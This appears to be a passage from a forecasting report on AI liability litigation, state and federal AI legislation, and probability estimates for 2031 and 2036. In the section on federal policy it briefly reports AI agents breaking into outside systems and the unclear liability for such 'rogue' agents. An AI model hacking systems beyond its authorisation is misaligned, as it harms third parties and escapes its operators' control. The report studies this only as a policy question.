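The terms of a settlement seem to matter more than its size. *Mandating Change* (Hirsh and Cha, 2017) examined about 500 high-profile discrimination suits that ended between 1996 and 2008. White women, Black women and Black men all gained management jobs when a company had to adopt specific hiring or promotion plans and accept monitoring. Policies meant to reduce bias helped only white women, and policies that told workers about their rights were associated with a decline in diversity. The most expensive payouts did not help and sometimes made things worse. *For Law and Markets* (Hirsh and Cha, 2018) found gains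 after suits that lowered the company's share price, drew national news coverage and required new policies, but none from costly payouts alone.

These findings fit the distinction in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2017) between lawsuits and federal compliance reviews. Lawsuits make discrimination expensive, while in compliance reviews officials examine how an employer hires and promotes people and request changes to its routines. The settlements that worked best in Hirsh and Cha's data worked much like reviews, with a court's authority behind them.

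The SafeRent settlement is a small example of the same approach, since the company paid little but had to stop scoring tenants with vouchers. An employer can pay a large settlement out of one year's profits and keep the same screening rules, so the number of required changes in the 2036 question is a better guide to conduct than the $100 million payment in the 2031 question.

### Whether companies would have changed anyway

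Even when a company improves its product after a suit, customers or regulators might have led it to make the same change anyway. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that this is usually so for products that sell widely. Buyers avoid a car that catches fire, reporters cover the fires, and regulators set standards for fuel tanks. The benefit of lawsuits is only the safety they add beyond this. The two sides also spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive.

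They cite studies of three industries in which liability grew quickly:

- Makers of small aircraft paid $24 million to defend and settle claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than before.
- In a study of car deaths from 1950 to 1988, John Graham found no measurable effect of liability.
- Suits over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed the same.

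Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this is far too little evidence for abolishing a whole body of law, and that few laws could pass such a test. They think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much. They also argue that people injured by defective products should be able to hold the makers to account, whether or not this reduces accidents.

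The aircraft and vaccine figures are weak evidence that liability does not improve safety. Aircraft accident rates usually fall more slowly as they get lower. The vaccine figures cover only a decade, and a safer vaccine can take longer than that to develop and approve. Graham's five case studies of vehicle defects are more useful. He concluded that liability was not necessary for the improvement in any of them, but that it may have been enough to cause some improvements or bring them forward. Ford changed the fuel tank of its Pinto car amid lawsuits, bad publicity and new federal rules. Polinsky and Shavell accept that lawsuits can create such publicity and prompt regulators to act.

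Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies less well to much of AI. A federal agency must approve new medicines before they go on sale, but none approves hiring software or chatbots. Market pressure is also weak in hiring, because the vendor's customer is the employer, not the applicant. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, who can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Keller is a stranger to the vendor, as a pedestrian is to a robotaxi company. Chatbot users, by contrast, are customers. Chatbot companies made changes for teenagers amid press coverage and official inquiries as well as suits, much as Ford did with the Pinto.

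Lawsuits can also keep safer products from people. A later study of small aircraft, which Polinsky and Shavell cite, found that strict liability increased the accident rate because it reduced sales of new planes, so pilots kept flying older, more dangerous ones. The same could happen with robotaxis. If lawsuits slow Waymo's expansion and its low injury rate holds up, more passengers will ride with human drivers, who injure people more often.

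### Responses that leave the harm in place

Surveys could show how often companies give up an AI tool for fear of a suit, which records of injuries or patents can't. But existing surveys give little evidence of this. Most of the company lawyers in the Carlton Fields survey expected class actions over generative AI, but a company that expects a suit may set money aside and keep using the tool. The practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed rarely cited legal concerns, but they described only a handful of systems. A better survey would ask each company about the last AI tool it dropped or altered and request a document that gives the reason.

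A company can reduce its expected payments by making accidents rarer or less harmful. It can also reduce them by making victims less likely to sue or win, or by keeping fewer assets within their reach. Several common responses work mainly in this second way:

- A disclaimer tells users that the AI makes mistakes. OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat the defamation claim in Georgia, but they did not make the false statement less likely.
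- An arbitration clause keeps customers or applicants out of a group suit.
- An indemnity is a promise by one company to pay another's legal losses. It can improve safety if the vendor pays and can fix the tool, but an employer that no longer pays has less reason to check how it has set the tool up.
- A company that keeps fewer records gives plaintiffs less to work with, and the missing ages in the Workday case show how much that can matter. Federal rules limit this tactic by requiring most employers to keep job applications for at least a year.
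- A subsidiary with few assets can run the risky service, so that a large judgment bankrupts the subsidiary and spares its parent, unless a court holds the parent responsible too.

None of these would count as a change in the 2036 question, because the AI system works as before and serves the same purpose. A requirement that a person approve each decision is harder to classify. If the reviewer looks closely at each case, the software has gone from deciding to advising, and applicants or patients may benefit. But a review can be as cursory as those ProPublica described at Cigna. If coders count every new human review as a change in the system's purpose, the total will include some reviews that make no difference to anyone, so they should ask for evidence that reviewers sometimes overrule the software.

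## Laws and court rulings that could replace lawsuits or multiply them

Legislatures can define what counts as a real human review, as Colorado has done. From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado can ask for a trained person to reconsider when a company uses software to help turn them down for a job, home, loan or insurance policy. The reviewer must have the power to overrule the software and may not simply defer to it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Such a law can replace private suits because companies change their conduct before anyone sues, but it can also lead to more suits because people learn about software they would never have suspected.

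### Colorado's two laws

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a general law on AI in important decisions. It would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination by their software, assess its effects every year and run a risk-management programme. Industry called the duties unworkable, and the state postponed them. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, report that the federal government moved to join xAI's side, the first time it had done so in a challenge to a state AI law. The attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and on 14 May the governor signed a repeal before the 2024 act had taken effect.

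The replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination and relies on disclosure. A company must announce that it uses the software, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the software materially influences a refusal, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for the human review, which the company must provide if it is commercially reasonable. Each violation can cost up to $20,000. But until 2030 the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem first, so most enforcement will probably consist of a letter from the attorney general and a correction by the company. Under the coding rule, changes made that way count as "rules without a suit".

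Colorado's new AI law takes effect on the day the 2036 count begins, so the count excludes changes that companies made during 2026 to prepare for the law. The law could also take effect later than planned. The court order that paused the old act also covers any replacement, and it lasts until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

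Private parties can't sue for a breach of Colorado's new law. But if Ruth Keller had applied for a job there, she would have written confirmation that software influenced her rejection, and she could use it in a suit under the state's discrimination law. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that under the new law, the court in such a suit divides liability between the developer and the employer according to fault. The developer generally isn't liable if the employer used the tool in a way its documents didn't allow. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Developers and employers could still blame each other, but that would hurt a plaintiff less if she sued both.

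Colorado has less than 2% of the US population, so its effect on the national count depends mostly on whether employers send the same notices everywhere.

### State laws that invite private suits

California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

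The fixed sum matches the lower tier of damages in the Illinois biometric law. If an operator failed to send one required reminder to each of 100,000 Californian teenagers, and all of them could show an injury, it would owe $100 million. The main difference is that California's law requires an injury. Illinois suits were filed faster after the state's highest court ruled that people could sue over a violation alone, and California's wording makes a similar ruling unlikely. California's law will therefore probably add a claim to suits that families would have brought anyway, and produce fewer suits of its own than the Illinois law did.

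Illinois's rule on AI in employment, also in force since 1 January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, even if they didn't intend it, and requires them to give notice that they use AI. The rule is part of the Illinois Human Rights Act, so a worker can file a charge with the state and then sue in a state court. The state route matters because the federal appeals court that covers Illinois does not let applicants bring federal age claims over unequal results.

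The rule covers recruitment and hiring, but it forbids discrimination against "employees" and requires notice to "an employee". Employers will argue, as Workday did about the federal age law, that this wording excludes applicants. The rule also sets no fixed damages for plaintiffs and applies to employers, not directly to vendors. None of the leading hiring cases has relied on it so far.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants states to go further and has published model bills. One would treat an AI developer as the manufacturer of its model and void contracts that push its liability onto smaller companies. Another would impose strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute argues that victims can't see the design and training choices they would otherwise have to criticise.

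### What the president can do alone

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. Private plaintiffs can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and only Congress or the courts can remove it. The order therefore leaves private suits as the main federal remedy for unequal results.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order singled out Colorado's. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The task force did not need to win in Colorado, because legislators there replaced the law within weeks of xAI's suit, although their working group had been drafting changes since 2024. The order does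 not target the older law behind Keller's age claim and Megan Garcia's negligence claim.

### What Congress has proposed

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. A bill that displaced only state AI statutes would leave nearly all the suits described so far untouched. It would also remove some competing rules, so it could raise the share of changes due to private suits. A bill that also displaced the common law would end most chatbot cases.

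In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. According to PYMNTS, the ban's wording covered "legal impediments" on liability as well as design. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the ban would block wrongful-death suits, because the Supreme Court has held that "regulating" can include the common law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

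The White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework that would shield developers from lawsuits and override state laws on developer liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). DHInsights reports that it would also stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. Read broadly, that provision could have covered the suits over the Florida State University shooting and the murder of Suzanne Adams.

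By the autumn the administration was speaking in favor of liability. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety depends on creators being "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent was arguing against new rules, and relying on lawsuits commits the administration to little when the law on rogue agents is so unclear. The main hacking statute requires intent, and Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human without anyone being liable. Still, it would be awkward for the administration to back a broad shield after praising liability.

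Most of the 2026 bills would leave the common law unchanged. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws on the use of AI would survive. So would common-law remedies, including product liability (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The law firm McGuireWoods concluded in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that many of the legal risks for businesses that use AI would stay the same. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed apart from its preemption, which he considers so sweeping that the draft would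 do more harm than good as written.

In July the same sponsors introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a model for an initial 45 days if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would also make licensed auditors immune from suits over the catastrophic risks they assess, unless someone dies or is seriously injured and the plaintiff proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Following the rules would protect an auditor from a finding of wilful misconduct. Like the 1998 protection for implant suppliers, this immunity covers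 a company that helps with the product but not the one that makes it. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell whether it would affect the common law. Trump has hinted that he would not sign it, saying the government already had enough power to regulate and sue technology companies, according to *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story.

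Other bills would make suits easier. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim against developers for defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Individuals, classes and attorneys general could sue, and the act would cover suits filed after it passed even if the harm came earlier. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy want to make companies liable, in civil and criminal courts, when their agents hack others (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October 2026, goes furthest because it would make developers liable for harm their agents do even if the developers had taken reasonable care.

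| Proposal | Effect on state AI statutes | Effect on common-law claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, 2025 (failed) | Blocks enforcement | Probably blocks many |
| RISE Act, 2025 | Overrides state liability rules in its field | Shields developers when professionals such as doctors use their tools, barring recklessness |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Overrides conflicting laws only | Adds a federal claim |
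| White House framework, March 2026 | Overrides those on developers | Limits developers' liability |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Overrides some | Adds a duty of care and keeps general state law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Overrides those on model development | Keeps them |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | One national standard on catastrophic risk | Makes licensed auditors immune |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Overrides them | Unknown |
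| Hawley–Murphy bill, October 2026 | Not its subject | Adds liability for hacking by agents |
| CLAIM Act, October 2026 | Not its subject | Makes developers liable without fault |

Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. In the next Congress, a shield for developers would have to pass a Senate in which most members voted to strike out the 2025 ban. The CLAIM Act would face a Republican president, who could veto it until January 2029. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of the Republican party on the subject. A compromise that addresses catastrophic risk but does little about ordinary injuries looks more likely than either the shield or the CLAIM Act.

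### How a court can find a shield in a statute

A federal law can also block suits that its authors never discussed. In Cipollone v. Liggett Group, in 1992, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" about cigarette advertising also barred some common-law claims over missing warnings, because a jury verdict imposes a requirement too. In Riegel v. Medtronic, in 2008, the Court applied the same reasoning to medical devices that federal regulators had approved in detail before sale. A judge then dismissed a large group of suits over Medtronic's heart wires, but the company settled for $268 million while the plaintiffs were appealing.

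In 2002, by contrast, the Court held that a man could sue over his wife's death from an unguarded propeller despite a ban on state boat-safety laws that used the phrase "a law or regulation". A summary of the Great American AI Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office uses nearly the same phrase, and the draft act also expressly preserves common-law remedies.

A clause in a federal law that preserves state lawsuits protects them well but not completely. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. The federal car-safety statute preserved common-law liability, but regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Supreme Court ruled that her claim conflicted with that decision, so federal law barred it. If a federal official or licensed auditor accepts an AI developer's safety plan, the developer will make the same argument.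 The argument would be stronger in a lawsuit over a catastrophic risk, which the plan covers, than in one over a hiring score.

No AI bill has created an approval process like the one for medical devices. If Congress creates one, Riegel suggests that it could end most suits over approved systems, even if no one in Congress describes it as protection from lawsuits.

### Industries that won protection and industries that didn't

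Congress has given four industries substantial protection from injury suits after a crisis.

| Industry | What came first | Protection | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Companies stopped selling the whooping cough vaccine in 1984, causing a shortage | 1986: families must first apply to a compensation fund | 2 |
| Small aircraft | Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 | 1994: no suits against makers over most planes more than 18 years old | 8 |
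| Implant suppliers | DuPont restricted supplies in 1993 | 1998: suppliers of materials largely protected | 5 |
| Firearms | Cities began to sue in 1998 | 2005: most suits over crimes with guns barred | 7 |

In the first three cases, companies had left the market or cut off supplies, and their customers could say so. Parents could not get booster doses on time. American manufacturers sold about 18,000 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1993. Patients with failing heart valves had more influence in Congress than DuPont did. The gun makers hadn't left the market and were winning most of their lawsuits, but they had a well-organised movement of voters behind them.

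At least seven other campaigns for federal limits on lawsuits failed. Cigarette companies agreed in 1997 to pay $368.5 billion in return for limits on future suits, but the Senate bill that followed died the next year. A plan to replace asbestos suits with a $140 billion fund fell short in the Senate in 2006. The House voted twice to protect restaurants from obesity suits and repeatedly to cap awards against doctors, but the Senate passed neither. President Clinton vetoed general limits on manufacturers' product liability in 1996. Makers of the fuel additive MTBE lost their proposed protection in negotiations over the 2005 energy bill, and businesses sought protection from Covid suits in 2020 but didn't get it.

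Four successes in eleven attempts is a rate of 36%, but the true rate is lower because campaigns that never reached a vote are easy to forget. AI companies also look more like the industries that failed to win protection. No AI company has withdrawn a widely needed product because of lawsuits, and no group of customers is asking Congress to protect a chatbot. But the industry has a lot of money and an argument about competition with China. There seems to be about a one in five chance that Congress will bar most injury or discrimination claims against AI developers by 2036. Narrow protection, for auditors or for tools that doctors use, is more likely.

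The best reason to raise that estimate would be the developer of a general-purpose model banning its customers from using it in hospitals and citing lawsuits as the cause.

Timing also limits how much a liability shield would hurt private suits. The four earlier shields came between two and eight years after a crisis began. At the median pace, a crisis that began in 2028 would lead to a shield in 2034, after many of the suits that matter for 2036 had ended. Most of the earlier shields also left pending suits alone or gave plaintiffs another way to be paid. The exception was the firearms law, which required judges to dismiss pending cases immediately.

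### Europe

The European Union chose to regulate high-risk AI in advance. The AI Act will require developers of software for hiring, credit and similar decisions to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed those duties until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The new Product Liability Directive will give private suits some help sooner. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers medically recognised psychological damage, so a family could sue over a chatbot.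 But under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so courts will face the same dispute that Judge Conway faced in Florida over whether a claim concerns a chatbot's design or its words.

The directive doesn't help Keller's European counterpart, because it doesn't cover discrimination or lost income without an injury. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped her by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and by making causation easier to prove. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. She can still rely on national discrimination laws, but she would need to show facts that suggest bias before the employer has to answer.

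Group suits are weaker in the EU than in the United States. Since 2023, approved consumer organisations have been able to sue on behalf of groups of consumers across the EU, including over breaches of the AI Act. Job applicants are not consumers, so these suits do not cover most hiring disputes. European courts rarely award punitive damages, and the losing side usually pays the winner's costs, which discourages speculative claims.

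In Europe, regulators are likely to remain the main legal limit on automated decisions. This affects the American forecast because Keller's vendor may sell the same software on both continents. If the vendor retests or redesigns the product for everyone in 2027 to meet the European rules, and says that is why, the coders will attribute the change to "rules without a suit". But an American plaintiff could also request the new logs and risk assessments in discovery, and they could contain the comparison by age that Mobley's lawyers have not been able to get.

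## Combining the evidence into dated probabilities

There is about a 25% chance that, by the end of 2036, private suits will have prompted more of the documented changes to consequential AI uses in the United States than either public enforcement or rules that companies obey without a suit. The chance that they will rank first among the four outcomes, as the main question for 2036 requires, is only about 5%, because most documented changes will probably have no recorded legal cause. All probabilities in this section are this report's own estimates.

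The 25% is a compromise between two estimates. Counting what happened in earlier waves of lawsuits gives 38%. Multiplying the chances of four things that all have to happen gives 16%.

### What earlier waves suggest

Under two of the four statutes that let people sue in earlier waves, private suits forced companies to change before public suits or new rules did. Private plaintiffs won the Duke Power ruling before the EEOC could sue private employers, and they won the Facebook and Clearview settlements in Illinois. After the 1991 Civil Rights Act, employers mostly moved disputes out of court, and the genetic-information law of 2008 produced few suits.

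Of the five products that drew injury suits, only Roundup changed because of private lawsuits. Regulators were already limiting exposure to asbestos, attorneys general obtained the changes to cigarette marketing and social media, and nobody obtained changes from fast-food companies. The wiretap and data-breach suits are still spreading, so they don't count either way.

Rates of 50% and 20% from so few cases could easily be due to luck. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so s successes in n cases give an estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2). That is 3/6, or 50%, for the statutes and 2/7, or 29%, for the products. The rule assumes that every underlying rate was equally likely before any cases came in. On that assumption, the true rate has a 90% chance of being between 19% and 81% for the statutes and between 6% and 58% for the products.

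Hiring, tenant screening and credit get the statute rate, and chatbots and driving get the product rate. Health coverage fits neither group because patients rely mainly on their contracts and benefit plans, so it gets the rate for all nine waves, which is 4/11, or 36%.

This method treats the first source of change as the main one, which won't always be true. It also depends on a few classifications. For example, classifying the Duke Power ruling as a success for the statute rather than for Willie Griggs would lower the final probability from 25% to 22%.

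### Four conditions in a row

Private suits will lead in a sector only if four conditions are met. The claims must stay legally available. Enough cases must get past motions, arbitration clauses and class certification. The suits must cost companies more than public enforcement and compliance do. Companies must respond by changing the AI, not only by paying or adding a disclaimer. Each percentage below assumes the conditions to its left have been met, so multiplying across a row gives the chance of all four.

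| Sector | Claims survive | Enough cases succeed | Suits cost more than regulation | Companies change the AI | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 90% | 60% | 70% | 50% | 19% |
| Tenant screening | 90% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 26% |
| Credit | 90% | 50% | 35% | 50% | 8% |
| Health coverage | 80% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Chatbots | 80% | 90% | 35% | 70% | 18% |
| Driving | 90% | 80% | 30% | 50% | 11% |

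The first column is high because a federal shield has about a one in five chance of passing by 2036 and would probably come too late to stop many suits. In hiring, Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, expects state AI employment laws to survive the leading federal draft. Chatbot suits face a serious free-speech defence, and Medicare law has ended most of the claims against UnitedHealth.

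Plaintiffs in injury cases don't need to certify a class, so more of their cases should succeed. Plaintiffs in hiring cases could still win through the Eightfold suit if their bias claims fail, because that suit does not require proof of bias.

The third column is lowest for driving, credit and chatbots because regulators can take robotaxis off the road and already supervise lenders, and attorneys general can demand far more from a chatbot company than one family can. Chatbot companies are the most likely to change their AI, at 70%, because they altered their products within weeks of being sued, though they seldom said the suits were the reason.

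Forecasts that depend on a long chain of conditions tend to give low probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecasting system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system listed several requirements that would all have to be met and answered 7%. That may be right, but a forecaster who lists requirements can miss other ways to reach the same result. For example, private suits could shape the use of AI in hiring more than regulation does, even if they cost less, because a settlement can specify a change to the software while a rule may require only a notice.

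### What suits and penalties would cost one hiring tool

To see where the 70% estimate for hiring comes from, suppose a tool like the one that rejected Ruth Keller turns down 1 million applicants a year, up to 20,000 of them in Colorado. The costs below are the combined costs to the vendor and its customers.

A group suit over automated decisions has an expected cost of about $3.7 million. If the chance of facing one is 5% a year, the expected yearly cost is $185,000. That falls to $11,000 with a 1% chance and the lowest estimate per suit, $1.1 million, and rises to $800,000 with a 10% chance and the highest estimate, $8 million.

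Colorado's maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation. If none of the 20,000 rejected applicants received the required explanation, the theoretical maximum would be $400 million. A 1 in 2,200 chance each year of paying that amount would have the same expected cost as the private suits.

The real chance is probably much lower. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the state's lawyers $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of an extra employee. Until 2030, the lawyers must usually let a company fix the problem first. A 1% chance each year of a $500,000 settlement seems more realistic, which gives an expected cost of $5,000 a year. If 2% of rejected applicants ask for a human review and each review takes $50 of staff time, compliance adds $20,000. Colorado's law then costs $25,000 a year, about a seventh of the cost of private suits.

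That would justify a probability above 70% if Colorado were the only state with such rules. But California's requirements for automated decisions start on the same day, 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026), and California has about six and a half times as many people. At the same cost per applicant, the two states' rules would together cost about $188,000, almost the same as private suits. With a third large state, regulation would cost more than private suits.

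### Averaging the two estimates

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. Averaging two log odds, the logarithms of the odds, is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root. For hiring, the earlier waves give 50%, or odds of 1, and the chain gives 19%, or odds of 0.235. The square root of 1 × 0.235 is 0.485, which converts back to a probability of 0.485/1.485, or 33%.

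*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares common formulas for combining two probabilities. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the results ranged from 0.55 to 0.86. Averaging in log odds, which means multiplying the odds and taking the square root, gave 0.57. The paper shows that this method is exact when both reports repeat the same evidence. Multiplying the odds without taking the square root is right when the reports start from 50% and use independent evidence.

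*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of two experts who know nothing about a coin's bias and each see one flip land heads. By Laplace's rule, each gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next flip. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 3/4 if they watched different flips. Extremizing means pushing an average forecast away from 50% to account for independent evidence, and it has improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

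Extremizing would be a mistake here because it would double-count the few cases that both estimates rely on, including the Meta settlement. Treating the two estimates as fully independent would cut the overall result from 25% to about 10%. The log-odds average isn't exact either, since two estimates based on identical evidence should agree and these don't.

| Sector | Earlier waves | Chain | Combined | Weight |
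|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 50% | 19% | 33% | 20% |
| Tenant screening | 50% | 26% | 37% | 10% |
| Credit | 50% | 8% | 23% | 10% |
| Health coverage | 36% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Chatbots | 29% | 18% | 23% | 35% |
| Driving | 29% | 11% | 18% | 10% |
| All sectors | 38% | 16% | 25% | 100% |

Each sector's weight is the chance that it decides which legal source leads overall. Chatbots get the largest weight because both families and states are suing over them, so they should produce many of the documented changes. The sectors are alternatives, and Tammet and colleagues show that a plain weighted average is correct when the uncertainty is about which of several cases applies. The table leaves out some uses that also count, such as policing, on the assumption that they behave like the average.

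Fewer suits will have finished by the end of 2031, since a group suit filed now would reach trial in late 2030. Halving the probability of the second condition in the chain for hiring, tenant, credit and health cases, and cutting it by a quarter for chatbot and driving cases, lowers the 25% estimate to 20%.

### How well anyone forecasts lawsuits

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) covers 102,721 civil cases from 12 states. Plaintiffs lost 44%, won 22% and settled 34%. The researchers trained a model on the older cases and had it forecast the newer ones, using only what was on file at each point. The model was right 61% of the time, while always guessing "settlement" would have been right 45% of the time. When it gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it was that confident for only about one document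 in twenty.

Once the researchers controlled for case length, new filings did not make the forecasts more certain. Federal cases, cases with corporate defendants and long cases were harder to predict. The Workday case has all three features, so a forecaster should not be confident about its next ruling. Injury suits were the easiest to predict, which should help with chatbot cases in state courts. But the model's most useful predictors were the results of similar earlier cases, and there are few of those for chatbot suits.

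Forecasters do better on the Supreme Court, where they know the judges and their records. The model in *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) predicted 82% of one term's cases correctly, compared with 76% for a crowd of human forecasters and about 70% for earlier algorithms. One term contains too few cases to be sure of the ranking. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington 2026) tested four general-purpose language models on the next term and found that much of their apparent skill came from the justices' usual ideological alignment. The models predicted political splits in cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. AI suits could also end in procedural rulings that don't settle any questions about the software.

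Lawyers forecast their own cases poorly. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers with a case set for trial to name a minimum goal and estimate their chance of reaching it. The lawyers often overestimated that chance, and those with more experience were no more accurate, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. This is a reason to discount what lawyers on either side predict about AI suits.

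More elaborate methods don't always help. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a complex rule for merging legal evidence did worse than chance on the cases where it was most confident. Another method was badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted one parameter. By July 2026, the best AI forecasting systems roughly matched the best human forecasters, but Astral Codex Ten notes that there is much less evidence on how well they handle long-term questions about a whole society.

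Nearly all this research concerns single cases that end within a few years, so a forecast of what thousands of companies will do by 2036 needs wider ranges than the two estimates suggest. The odds in those estimates differ by a factor of a little over three, so each is within a factor of two of the combined odds. The ranges below allow the combined odds to be three times too high or too low, which means the 25% could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

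### The probabilities for 2031 and 2036

To rank first, private suits must also account for more changes than "none of these", the outcome for changes without a documented legal cause. If the leading legal source accounts for half of all legally prompted changes, it can rank first only when the law prompts more than two-thirds of all changes. In Chappidi and Singh's study, legal concerns played a part in at most 42% of the cases, usually alongside other reasons. Legal action made up only 13% of the factors that Redden and colleagues counted.

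Both studies mostly cover years with fewer AI suits and statutes, so the share should rise. The chance that a legal source comes first is about 15% by the end of 2031 and 20% by the end of 2036. Private suits account for 20% of the first figure and 25% of the second, or 3% and 5% overall. Public enforcement accounts for the largest part because state settlements get news coverage, while quiet compliance rarely appears on incident lists.

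| Outcome with the largest share of changes | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 85% (65–94%) | 80% (57–92%) |
| Public enforcement | 8% (3–21%) | 9% (3–23%) |
| Rules without a suit | 4% (1–11%) | 6% (2–16%) |
| Private suits | 3% (1–8%) | 5% (2–14%) |

These figures assume that the coders find at least 50 qualifying changes. The chance that they will have found fewer is perhaps one in three by 2031 and one in ten by 2036.

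The result depends most on how the coders treat undocumented changes. If they dropped "none of these" and compared only the legal sources, the result would rise from 5% to 25%. That 25% is most sensitive to the third condition, whether suits cost more than regulation. Raising or lowering its probability by 15 points in every sector gives 29% or 21%, while the same shift in any other condition changes the result by about three points or less.

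The other three questions from the start of the forecast have these answers:

| Question | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A private suit produces a payment of at least $100 million by the end of 2031 | 70% | 44–88% |
| Private suits require changes at ten or more companies by the end of 2036 | 30% | 13–56% |
| Private plaintiffs file 500 or more suits over deaths linked to chatbots by the end of 2031 | 35% | 15–62% |

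Much of the first figure comes from the RealPage rent settlement. It has about a 90% chance of final approval, and there is a 50% chance that scorers will count rent-setting software as consequential AI, so its chance of qualifying is about 45%. The chance that some other case, such as a crash verdict or a group settlement over chatbots, reaches $100 million is similar. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.55 × 0.55, or about 70%.

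The low, middle and high projections of group suits would lead to required changes at about 2.5, 6 and 14 more companies. SafeRent already counts, so nine more are needed to reach the question's threshold of ten. Weighting the projections at 40%, 35% and 25%, and allowing for chance with a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events), gives a 30% probability of reaching it.

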